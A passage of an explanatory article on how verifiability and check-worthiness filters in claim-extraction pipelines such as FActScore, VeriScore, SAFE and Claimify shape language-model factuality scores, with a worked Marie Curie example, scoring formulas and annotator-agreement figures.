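# Which model claims get checked: verifiability filters and their effect on factuality scores

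## How is a factuality score calculated?

A factuality score estimates how much of what a language model writes is true, or at least backed by evidence. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare training methods. Short answers are easy to score. A model asked for the capital of Australia either writes "Canberra" or gets it wrong. Long answers are harder because they mix true and false statements with sentences that are neither, such as opinions and advice. Someone has to choose which statements to count before calculating a percentage. A filter is any step used to make this choice, and it is often just a written instruction to another language model.

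Here is an invented answer to a request for a short life of Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. She moved to Paris in 1895. Her life is an inspiration to us all. You should visit her museum in Warsaw.

One date is wrong, since Curie moved to Paris in 1891. The fourth sentence is an opinion and the fifth is advice. Depending on how the filter treats those two sentences, the answer scores 40%, 67% or 75%.

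### The pipeline

Most methods for long answers use a scheme called decompose-then-verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes it in four steps. A language model first breaks each sentence into "verifiable subclaims", and the word "verifiable" is the only filter in the scheme. A search component then fetches evidence for each subclaim, a verifier labels the subclaim supported or not supported, and a last step combines the labels.

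Claim extraction, the splitting step, turns the answer into short statements that a checker can look up one at a time. "She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" becomes two claims, each with Curie's name in place of the pronoun. Splitting has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence divides into one claim per state, but an extractor could also produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". These fragments are true, so each would add a point to the score.

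The next step is to decide which statements count. A verifiable claim is, roughly, one that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. Some pipelines select these claims with a separate classifier, and others with a few lines in the extraction prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that model, prints its prompt in full. Under this prompt, the extracting model should list only real-world facts, ignore anything imaginative, keep only claims relevant to the question, and list a repeated claim once. Each of these rules changes which statements are included in the percentage.

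The next steps are retrieval and verification. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which introduces a metric for answers that mix verifiable and unverifiable content, uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against up to ten results. In principle, a claim can be supported, contradicted or inconclusive (the evidence does not settle it), but Song and colleagues merged the last two categories into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 176. The evidence contradicted nine of the other 144. An "unsupported" claim in a score of this kind is therefore usually one that the search failed to confirm, rather than one shown to be false.

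Researchers still use this scheme. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune models on what they already know, evaluates them in the same three steps used in 2023 (decompose, retrieve, verify). It notes that implementations differ in how finely they split responses and in what extra filtering they do. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses VeriScore as a baseline, along with SAFE, a 2024 pipeline that checks individual facts by web search.

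### FActScore and factual precision

The 2023 original is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined it as the percentage of "atomic facts" in an answer that a given knowledge source supports, an atomic fact being a short sentence with one piece of information. Written with S for the number of supported claims and T for the total number counted, the score of one answer is its factual precision:

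P = S / T

A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers. This definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

FActScore had no verifiability filter. Min and colleagues avoided the need for one by asking models for biographies, which they considered to consist of objective and specific statements. The biographies covered 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators revised a machine-made list of atomic facts and labelled each one after checking it against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. These scores are now out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps both its assumptions and its formula.

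Without a filter, some subjective claims were counted as unsupported facts even in biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts to find out why a system with a search engine did so badly, and five were subjective. One was a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia as if it were fact.

The annotators could also mark a fact "Irrelevant" if it did not belong in the biography and needed no check, but those facts stayed in T. Recalculating the scores without them from the published shares raises ChatGPT from 58.3% to about 64.5% and PerplexityAI from 71.5% to about 85.4%, widening the gap from 13 points to 21. Excluding them is not obviously fairer, because some elaborated on false facts (a model wrongly puts an actress in a television series, then adds that the series is a TV show), and a model that produces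 many of these should arguably score lower.

Song and colleagues objected to using this method on other kinds of writing, because an extractor that takes everything will turn hypotheticals and figures of speech into claims. One of their examples compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. No search result will support that comparison, so it counts toward T but not S, and the model loses points for a statement that wasn't meant as fact.

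### F1@K

Factual precision has a weakness that Min and colleagues pointed out themselves: a model can raise it by writing less. An answer consisting only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" has a factual precision of 100%. The usual repair is F1@K, which Song and colleagues took over from SAFE. It adds a recall term,

R = min(S / K, 1)

where K is the number of supported claims at which an answer earns full marks for completeness. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number:

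F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

with a score of zero if the answer has no supported claims at all. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), which makes the filter's influence easy to see. Leaving out an unsupported statement shrinks T. Letting in another supported one raises both S and T, and the score goes up.

The two measures can rank models quite differently. In 2024 results recounted in *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest factual precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, because its answers were brief. A single answer with Haiku's two scores would contain about 39 supported claims, well short of 64.

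Evaluators choose K, and a higher K favours longer answers. For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted per answer across all models, so a looser filter tends to raise K as well as T.

Here is the Curie answer under three counting rules, with each sentence treated as one claim and K set to 4 for this example.

| What counts | S | T | Factual precision | F1@4 |
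|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sentences, with the opinion and the advice counted as unsupported | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Only the sentences on birth, prizes and Paris | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Those three, plus "There is a Marie Curie museum in Warsaw" | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The museum claim comes from the advice, which presupposes that the museum exists. A verifier can check that, although the recommendation itself cannot be true or false. The answer is the same in every row. The score also depends on how the extractor splits sentences into claims. If it makes two claims from the birth sentence and two from the prizes, the middle row becomes four supported claims out of five, or 0.80.

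Averaging scores over many answers also requires a rule for answers in which the extractor finds no claims. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Counting them as zero would have lowered ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%. VeriScore's formula gives answers with no claims a zero, which can lower the average substantially. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which compares training methods using VeriScore, reports a factual precision of 0.101 for a method called FAITH on one set of prompts. Excluding the responses with no claims raises that figure to 0.781.

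### Scoring whole responses

P and F1@K give partial credit. The alternative is to fail any response that contains a wrong claim and report the share of responses that pass (or fail). This is probably closer to what some users care about, since one invented case can make an otherwise accurate legal memo unusable. It is also much harsher on long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has no errors only 36% of the time.

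OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports both the share of factual claims with a minor or major error and the share of responses with at least one major error. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the older model o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% wrong against 12.9%) but worse by responses (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, and the two measures differ in severity as well as in unit, so the reversal may not mean much. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses had a major error. With seven or eight claims per response, independent errors at a 4.5% rate would put at least one error in about 29% of responses. Either most of the errors were minor or they clustered in a few responses, and the chart does not show which.

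A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the share of responses with at least one error, measured on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI warned that such a sample is much harder than ordinary traffic. The result is therefore not comparable with the GPT-5 figures, although both are called hallucination rates. Outsiders can have trouble telling what such a rate measures. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

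### Factuality and grounding

So far "supported" has meant supported by Wikipedia or the web, which are imperfect stand-ins for the truth. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three. Grounding instead means support in one specified source, such as a document that the user supplies or a page that the answer cites. If the supplied document says Curie moved to Paris in 1895, the sentence giving that year is grounded even though it is false. The sentence about her Nobel Prizes is true, but it is ungrounded if the document never mentions them.

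*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built at Google. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and an instruction to use only that document. Three judge models each read the whole response and pass it only if every claim either has support in the prompt or does "not require grounding". The judges also count evasive responses as inaccurate. For example, a model asked why revenue fell in the third quarter might write only that the company faced challenges, which is grounded but useless. This rule serves roughly the same purpose as the recall term in F1@K. The version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) keeps the prompts but uses newer judge models.

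The exemption for claims that need no grounding is also a filter, and it can decide the result of an all-or-nothing test. The Curie answer fails such a test because it gives the wrong year, regardless of how the judge rates its other claims (assuming the document gives the correct year). If the year were corrected, the verdict may depend entirely on whether the judge exempts "Her life is an inspiration to us all".

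### Two meanings of precision and recall

Precision and recall are also the standard measures of a classifier, such as a verifiability filter. Filter precision is the share of the statements it passes that are truly verifiable, and filter recall is the share of the truly verifiable statements that it passes. Both measure the filter, while factual precision and the recall term in F1@K measure the answer.

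The two pairs of measures can give very different results. Suppose the sentences on birth, prizes and Paris are the verifiable part of the Curie answer. A filter that passes all five sentences has a filter precision of 3/5 and perfect filter recall, and the answer's factual precision is 2/5. A filter that passes only the sentences on birth and prizes has perfect filter precision and a filter recall of 2/3, but the answer's factual precision rises to 100% because the filter missed the one false claim, about Paris.

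"Recall" is the more ambiguous of the two terms. Filter recall is measured against a reference list of the verifiable statements in the answer, which people normally draw up. The recall term in F1@K uses the number K instead of a list, so an answer can reach full recall while leaving out the most important fact about its subject. *EAVer* (2026), which presents a verifier that decides when to search, defines recall another way. It matches the extracted claims one-to-one with a reference set by the similarity of their wording, and calculates extraction precision and recall from the matches. Like filter recall, those figures fall when the extractor misses a claim, but they also fall when it splits a verifiable claim into too many pieces.

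## What makes a statement verifiable or worth checking?

A reference list of verifiable statements requires a definition of "verifiable". Researchers have proposed several, which classify promises, hedges and personal facts differently. Political fact-checkers also ask whether a statement is worth checking, and some filters for model answers apply a similar test. OpenAI's GPT-5 prompt, for instance, excludes claims that are irrelevant to the user's question, even if they are easy to check.

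### Definitions of a verifiable claim

In VeriScore, Song and colleagues define verifiable claims as those that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". They took the idea of events and states from linguistics, where an event is a change (Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993) and a state is a condition that holds (Westborough is a town in Massachusetts). The modifiers are details of time, place or relation that tie the claim to something in the real world. Including them makes claims longer. In samples of 200, the claims that GPT-4 extracted from its own answers to everyday questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims about people.

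Song and colleagues call this a working definition, and one of their examples shows why. It says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. That could describe a single state, or one event (the victory) and two states. The definition also doesn't require that evidence could settle whether a claim is true. "Solidified" describes a change, so the sentence seems to qualify, but it is hard to picture a search result that would show a reputation solidifying.

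*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a fact as an assertion that empirical evidence can objectively show to be true or false. A factual claim is any statement that explicitly presents such a fact, even if it also contains an opinion. The test is whether the statement is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what to look up. "Birmingham is small" fails. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but a checker still wouldn't know whether to compare area or population. Adding "in population size" settles that. The word "explicitly" matters because almost any sentence takes some fact for granted. For example, "The pizza is delicious" assumes that pizza is a food, but does not present this as a fact.

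Metropolitansky and Larson adopted this standard for Claimify, their claim extraction method, and for the annotators who labelled its test data. Their guidelines counted a sentence if any part of it was verifiable. Annotators had to ignore whether evidence exists, whether the sentence has a citation and whether it is relevant to the question. Sentences that only introduce a list, such as a statement that climate change has had several economic effects, usually did not count.

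None of these researchers limited how difficult a check could be, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules Full Fact's staff and academic partners wrote for spotting claims on political television. The rules excluded statements like "I woke up at 7am today" because checkers need readily available evidence, even though such a statement is true or false and a phone's alarm log might prove it. Models also make claims about private meetings and unpublished sales figures. These are verifiable in principle, but a verifier that relies on web search will usually mark them unsupported.

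### Check-worthy claims

Political fact-checkers hear far more claims than they can investigate, so they have to choose. ClaimBuster is an early system for helping them do so. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, describe its data: 23,533 sentences spoken by the candidates in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Paid annotators, most of them students, sorted the sentences into three classes:

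- non-factual, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program"
- factual but unimportant, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister"
- check-worthy, such as "My opponent opposed the missile defenses"

A factual sentence is check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true, and unimportant otherwise. About 66% of the sentences were non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy. A perfect verifiability filter would therefore pass about 34% of these sentences, and a perfect check-worthiness filter would pass about 24%.

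CheckThat! is a series of shared tasks, in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Its first edition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018), relied on journalists' choices of what to check rather than on hired annotators. A sentence from a debate counted as check-worthy if FactCheck.org had checked it. Arslan and colleagues objected that one organisation's selection may be biased. Fact-checkers also comment on a claim only once, so the organisers had to find and label later repetitions by hand.

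*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) still treats check-worthiness as the first step in fact-checking, and defines it as whether people should spend effort checking a claim. Its three tasks, however, all concern later steps, such as verifying claims about numbers and dates or writing the full fact-checking article.

*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 123,722 texts in 16 languages, gives the most explicit recent criteria. It describes check-worthiness as a continuum but labels it as yes or no. A claim qualifies if it has implications for something like public health or safety, is controversial, could influence opinion or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. It does not qualify if it is subjective, trivial, common knowledge or of little consequence. These criteria can conflict. For example, a president's remark that it rained yesterday is trivial but comes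 from an influential source.

Hyben and colleagues treat Wikipedia as common knowledge and label every sentence they took from it as not check-worthy. A filter trained on such labels could well leave out claims about Marie Curie's birthplace and her Nobel Prizes, which are the kind of claims FActScore counts.

Check-worthiness and verifiability are different properties, and Ni and colleagues found statements in the 2021 CheckThat! data that had only one of them. A tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown was labelled "not check-worthy", although anyone could verify it. Another tweet, which accused Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people, was labelled check-worthy, although no evidence could settle what they intended. A filter trained on these labels would pass some statements that no verifier can resolve.

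### Is check-worthiness too subjective to use?

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues argued that judging importance is an editor's job and does not belong in the definition of a claim. Importance depends on context and keeps changing. In Britain, for example, claims about the European Union mattered much more after the 2016 referendum.

Ni and colleagues add that whether a claim is worth checking depends on who is judging. A climate scientist may find it self-evident that human-induced climate change is a severe threat, while a sceptic would want the claim checked. Annotators can't tell from the sentence alone whether a claim is controversial, so they have to know this already. A classifier trained on past controversies may also miss new ones. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) concludes that labels for political speeches are much more subjective than labels for Twitter rumours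 or for Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags.

Somebody still has to choose which claims to check. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted only about 160 fact-checking organisations in the world. Arslan and colleagues thought automatic ranking might reduce human bias in the choice. Ni and colleagues accept that the eventual aim is to find claims that are both verifiable and worth checking. They suggest judging importance by context, such as whether the speaker is influential and the topic disputed.

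Language models can now do much of the work, but the constraint remains. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) describes a fact-checking startup for which running a large model on every incoming claim is too slow and expensive. The paper also reports that editors' ideas of what deserves checking vary over time and between topics, which supports the objection as much as the reply.

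The reply is convincing for a newsroom but much weaker for a factuality score, because the evaluator decides how many answers to test and can check every claim in a smaller sample. In 2024 Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on evaluating 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 per answer. That cost is a reason to test fewer answers or use a cheaper verifier (they trained one), but not to skip dull claims. A better reason to consider importance is that a wrong drug dose should count for more than a wrong birthplace, but an evaluator can account for this by weighting claims differently, without removing any.

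### Borderline statements

Opinions are among the statements that cause trouble under every definition, because they often contain facts. "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is a verifiable but false claim. Adding "I believe" makes it an opinion, and some earlier datasets excluded all opinions. Ni and colleagues object that a false claim can do harm either way, so they count any statement that explicitly presents a fact. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify goes further by removing the opinion. Its guidelines reduce "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" to the claim that John is the CEO of Company X.

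Advice is neither true nor false, so these rules exclude sentences like "Try to show appreciation to your friends", as do those of Song and colleagues. Some advice depends on a factual belief, though. An answer that told a reader to take antibiotics for flu would contain no verifiable claim under these rules, even though the advice is bad because antibiotics don't work against viruses. An extractor could rewrite the advice as "Antibiotics treat flu", but that claim was not explicit in the answer.

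A sentence alone does not always show whether it is advice or a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources." It is a recommendation if the list is introduced as steps businesses should take, but a checkable report of what a company did if the introduction is "Last year the company cut its emissions by:". Claimify uses only the five sentences on either side of an item to decide whether it is verifiable, so in a long list the introduction may be left out. Many answers in Metropolitansky and Larson's test data contained bulleted lists, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

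Researchers disagree about how to classify predictions and promises. Ni and colleagues count "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as verifiable because it is a pledge to improve roads. ClaimBuster's training material classes "I'm simply not going to do that" as non-factual because it is a promise. Full Fact counted predictions as claims, including the statement that the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects school funding to fall by 5% by 2019. That statement contains two claims. A checker could confirm at once whether the institute had made the forecast, but would have to wait until 2019 to find out whether it was right.

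A hedged statement can still be verifiable. Claimify rejected the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", and the model's explanation pointed to the word "could". But Claimify kept the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second, which also describes a possibility but includes a number astronomers can measure. Medical writing has many cases in between. "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" is a well-established finding in cautious language, and a filter that reacts to the word "may" would wrongly discard it.

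Common knowledge is easy to verify but may not be worth checking. Hyben and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a claim not worth checking. Full Fact tried a category for trivial claims and dropped it, partly because people could disagree about what is trivial. One annotator may read "The NHS is there for everyone" as a platitude, while another reads it as a claim about legal entitlement.

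Claims of absence can be harder to confirm than to refute. "I have no loans from Russia", from a 2016 debate, is labeled "check-worthy" in ClaimBuster. A single loan would disprove it, but proving it would take a complete record of the speaker's debts. The check is easy when somebody keeps such a record. In a speech that Ni and colleagues studied, the speaker was thankful that storms in Alaska had caused no deaths, which official records could confirm. Research can also support a claim that two things are unrelated, and Full Fact counted "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility" as a claim of this sort.

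Whether a causal statement can be verified depends largely on whether it is a testable hypothesis or an interpretation. "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" is testable, and false. Song and colleagues give a harder example: that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Historians can offer evidence for or against this, but probably no single document will settle it. Song and colleagues prefer to keep such a sentence whole because splitting it loses the point, and they found that long claims of this type tend to be inconclusive. Claimify removes interpretation where it can. From a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, it kept the statement that styles developed over time and across regions, and cut the claim that they reflect the creativity of a civilisation. A model that writes a lot of interpretation may therefore get "unsupported" verdicts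 from VeriScore on material that Claimify would not send to a verifier.

A vague claim, unlike an ambiguous one, gives no clear standard for judging it. VeriScore extracted the claim that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge", and Song and colleagues concluded that supporting it would take a large body of documents. Ni and colleagues admit that the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable claims is blurred. They accept "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because rankings exist, but consider "MIT is a good university" less verifiable.

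An ambiguous claim has several readings, each of which may be checkable. To check "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the sentence was written. Grammar can also make a claim ambiguous. The statement that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. When the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

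### How often do people agree?

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the share of paired labels that disagree, and E is the share that would disagree if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance similarly for two annotators.

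Metropolitansky and Larson had three people, one of them an author, label 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. The labellers practised on 18 answers in two rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.54 in the second, then to 0.72 in the final round, in which two people independently labelled each of the remaining answers.

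These alpha values are easier to judge as rates of disagreement. About 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim, so random labelling in that proportion would produce disagreement on about 47% of sentences (2 × 0.63 × 0.37). An alpha of 0.44 then corresponds to disagreement on roughly 26% of sentences, and 0.72 to roughly 13%. Both annotators were confident about 82% of the final-round sentences, and alpha for those was 0.86. If the mix of labels was similar throughout, they must have disagreed on around 40% of the rest, close to the 47% expected from random labelling.

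Recent figures for check-worthiness are lower, but they measure agreement between machines and people. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, applied ClaimBuster's three classes to claims from a white supremacist forum. The best of 12 open-weight models reached a kappa of 0.365 with a human annotator. Merging the two classes that need no checking raised it to 0.483, which Ocampo and colleagues call comparable to the agreement between humans in CheckThat! 2021. Bigger models did no better than smaller ones. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of real chatbot conversations, reports similar values for the best automatic method, with small differences between two ways of extracting claims.

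| Study | Task | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Seven categories of sentence from political TV | Volunteers | α = 0.46 |
| | Claim or not, with only quantities as claims | Volunteers | α = 0.70 |
| | Claim or not, with causes, laws and predictions added | Volunteers | α = 0.53 |
| Ni and colleagues | Verifiable or not, political speeches | Two experts | κ = 0.69 |
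| | Verifiable or not, COVID-19 tweets | Two experts | κ = 0.58 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Verifiable or not, chatbot answers | Trained annotators | α = 0.72 |
| *WildClaims* | Check-worthy or not, chatbot conversations | Best classifier and human labels | κ = 0.50 and 0.48 |
| Ocampo and colleagues | Three ClaimBuster classes, forum posts | Best model and one annotator | κ = 0.37 |
| | Check-worthy or not, forum posts | Best model and one annotator | κ = 0.48 |

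The Full Fact figures show that a narrower definition can raise agreement without improving the labels. All three rows use the same volunteer annotations, grouped differently. Alpha reached 0.70 when only statements of quantity counted as claims, but that grouping put "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" among the non-claims. The team chose the broader grouping despite its lower alpha because fact-checkers didn't want to miss anything.

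Selecting the annotators has a similar effect. ClaimBuster's labels come from the 101 participants, out of 405, who best matched three experts on hidden test sentences, but at least one of these 101 skipped about a fifth of the sentences as too uncertain to label. Their most common mistake on the test sentences was to call an unimportant claim check-worthy. Some of the resulting labels look odd for other purposes. Amatya and colleagues list "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state" among the sentences that a small model wrongly passed as check-worthy. Anyone can look up those dates, so a verifiability filter would be right to pass it.

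Disagreement between annotators also limits what "ground truth" can mean. Ni and colleagues' two experts debated each disputed sentence until they agreed, and their original labels matched the final ones about 93% of the time. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, one author annotated two of the three groups of answers, and that author's label prevailed in any dispute. The same author resolved the disputes in the third group. If annotators disagreed on 13% of sentences in every group, the author's fellow annotators would score only about 87% against the official labels. A filter that scores 90% on the same sentences may be closer to the author's reading without being better than those annotators at recognising verifiable statements. The author also helped to design one of the filters under test. Reporting a filter's accuracy separately for the sentences on which both annotators were confident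 would at least show how much of its error lies in the disputed cases.

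## How do pipelines choose which statements to check?

Two pipelines can use the same definition of "verifiable" and still check different statements. One may filter an answer before splitting it into claims and the other afterwards, and the filtering model may read a single sentence or the whole answer. "You should visit her museum in Warsaw", from the invented Curie answer, is a good test case because it is advice that assumes a checkable fact. The outcomes below are what each design's instructions suggest for this sentence, but a real model might not follow those instructions.

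### Extraction without a filter

FActScore's software splits an answer into sentences and gives each one separately to the language model InstructGPT, with instructions to break it into atomic facts. In an example from Min and colleagues, a sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight facts, three of which state only that a programme in the sentence is a TV show. Human annotators labelled two of the three "Irrelevant", a label that the automated version of FActScore doesn't have.

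The annotators also corrected how InstructGPT split text into facts. They merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so the model's facts were more often too small than too large. The automated version scores the facts without this correction, as does *OpenFActScore*, the 2025 reimplementation.

A model that reads one sentence at a time can't replace a pronoun with a name from an earlier sentence. Song and colleagues give the example of "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm in FActScore, because its verifier searches only the Wikipedia page of the person described. FActScore would probably extract "You should visit her museum" and "Her museum is in Warsaw" from the advice in the Curie answer. No encyclopedia could support the first, so it would count against the model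 that wrote the answer.

DnD, a 2024 method whose name stands for decomposition and decontextualization, uses a single prompt to split a sentence into claims and fill in the missing context. The model reads the whole paragraph, so it can turn "her museum" into "Marie Curie's museum". Metropolitansky and Larson, who compared DnD with five other methods, point out that it has no instructions for sentences without factual claims. DnD therefore filters out such a sentence only when the model declines to extract anything from it. GPT-4o, the model they used, sometimes did this, but in no consistent format. They treated any output without a readable claim as a decision that the sentence contained none.

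### Dropping claims after extraction

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) reuses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two more steps. A second prompt rewrites each claim, using the rest of the answer to clarify vague references. This is necessary because SAFE checks claims with Google, and a search for "His notable film credits include The Game" is unlikely to find the right man. A third prompt decides, again one claim at a time, whether the revised claim is relevant enough to check. SAFE leaves claims that aren't out of the score.

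The SAFE paper justifies its relevance check with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. The statement about the Nile is true and easy to verify, but it would earn the model a point for something nobody asked about. However, the check gives no reason to remove a relevant statement that can't be verified, such as an opinion about the tower's beauty.

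The Curie advice shows the same problem. After revision, it would read "You should visit Marie Curie's museum in Warsaw". A model could reasonably label that irrelevant to a short biography of Curie, or relevant because it is about her. If the claim is kept, a search will find the museum but can't establish that anyone should visit it.

Song and colleagues argue that the relevance check also removes claims that belong in the score. They used SAFE to extract 211 claims from five texts, and the check removed 11% of them. They judged 58% of the removed claims relevant. The rest were tautologies ("Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace") or not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have produced them. One of the relevant claims, from an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles, gave the construction dates of a Sicilian castle used as an example. The model may have rejected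 this claim because the dates don't describe the decoration, even though they are easy to check.

These percentages come to about 23 removed claims, 13 of them relevant, in a test by researchers proposing a rival metric. That sample is too small to estimate how often the check goes wrong, but it does show how the mistake arises. An example can be relevant to an answer even if a single fact about it, read alone, seems unrelated to the question. Song and colleagues also report that they never saw a model digress as it does in the hypothetical Nile example. If such digressions are rare, the check will find few irrelevant claims to remove.

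*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how to supervise AI systems on questions that are hard for the supervisor to judge, adds a verifiability filter to SAFE and adapts the pipeline to medical and legal cases with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes a limited number of sub-questions with one-sentence answers, choosing ones that bear directly on which option is correct and that a search engine could verify. Another prompt then checks separately whether a Google search could verify each statement. The pipeline therefore tests verifiability twice, but most of a long answer may never reach either test, because the model selects a few decisive facts instead of going through the text sentence by sentence.

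### Filtering in the extraction prompt

VeriScore replaces SAFE's three prompts with one. The extracting model receives one marked sentence of an answer at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after it. It should extract claims only from the marked sentence and use the others to work out what "she" or "the treaty" refers to. Song and colleagues also put the user's question at the front, because answers often leave out names and dates that are in the question. If the text doesn't answer a question and the paragraph has more than five sentences, they add the paragraph's first sentence instead.

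Under the instructions, the model should extract as many fine-grained facts as possible from the marked sentence, provided that a source such as Wikipedia could verify them. It should leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. Each fact should fit in one sentence and meet VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim. If the sentence contains no such fact, the model should write "No verifiable claim."

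The prompt also includes worked examples, 10 in the version for answers to questions and 13 in the version for other text. One example is a sentence with a quote from the basketball player Kevin Garnett, followed by speculation that the sport's history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The correct output keeps the fact that Garnett said the quoted words and drops the speculation. Another example is an anecdote about a family argument over wedding cake samples. Its sentences describe events and are either true or false, but the correct output is "No verifiable claim" because no public source could confirm them.

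"You should visit her museum in Warsaw" falls under the exclusion of suggestions and advice, so the model will probably output "No verifiable claim". But it could instead extract "Marie Curie has a museum in Warsaw", because it is also instructed to concentrate on named entities, and the Garnett example extracts a fact from a sentence that is mostly something else.

The filter lets through far more claims from some kinds of writing than from others, as it should. With GPT-4 as the extractor, Song and colleagues found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of recent non-fiction books, 0.92 in responses to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in short stories. Three raters also compared VeriScore's and SAFE's claim lists for the same texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. To save time and money, however, the researchers ran only SAFE's first two steps, so the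 comparison left out the relevance check, which is SAFE's only filter.

Song and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to copy GPT-4's extractions. They randomly discarded half of the examples in which GPT-4 had found nothing to verify, which left about 100,000 examples in total and reduced the share with no verifiable claim from roughly a half to a third. This may have made the small model slightly too likely to extract a claim. The researchers noticed that it sometimes extracts claims from text after the marked sentence. The window moves to that text next, so the same claim could be listed twice unless the software removes duplicates.

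### Filtering in stages

Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson designed, separates the decisions that VeriScore combines. It has three stages, each with its own prompt.

In the first stage, Selection, the model reads the user's question and a sentence with five sentences on either side. It can drop the sentence, keep it as it is or rewrite it to contain only verifiable material. For example, Claimify rewrote a sentence about organisms threatened by logging, mining and other human activities, keeping the threats but removing the prediction that the organisms might not survive much longer without conservation. Like the annotators' guidelines, the prompt disregards relevance to the question. It also tells the model to ignore unclear pronouns at this stage. Before deciding, the model must write out its reasoning, including arguments for different readings of the sentence.

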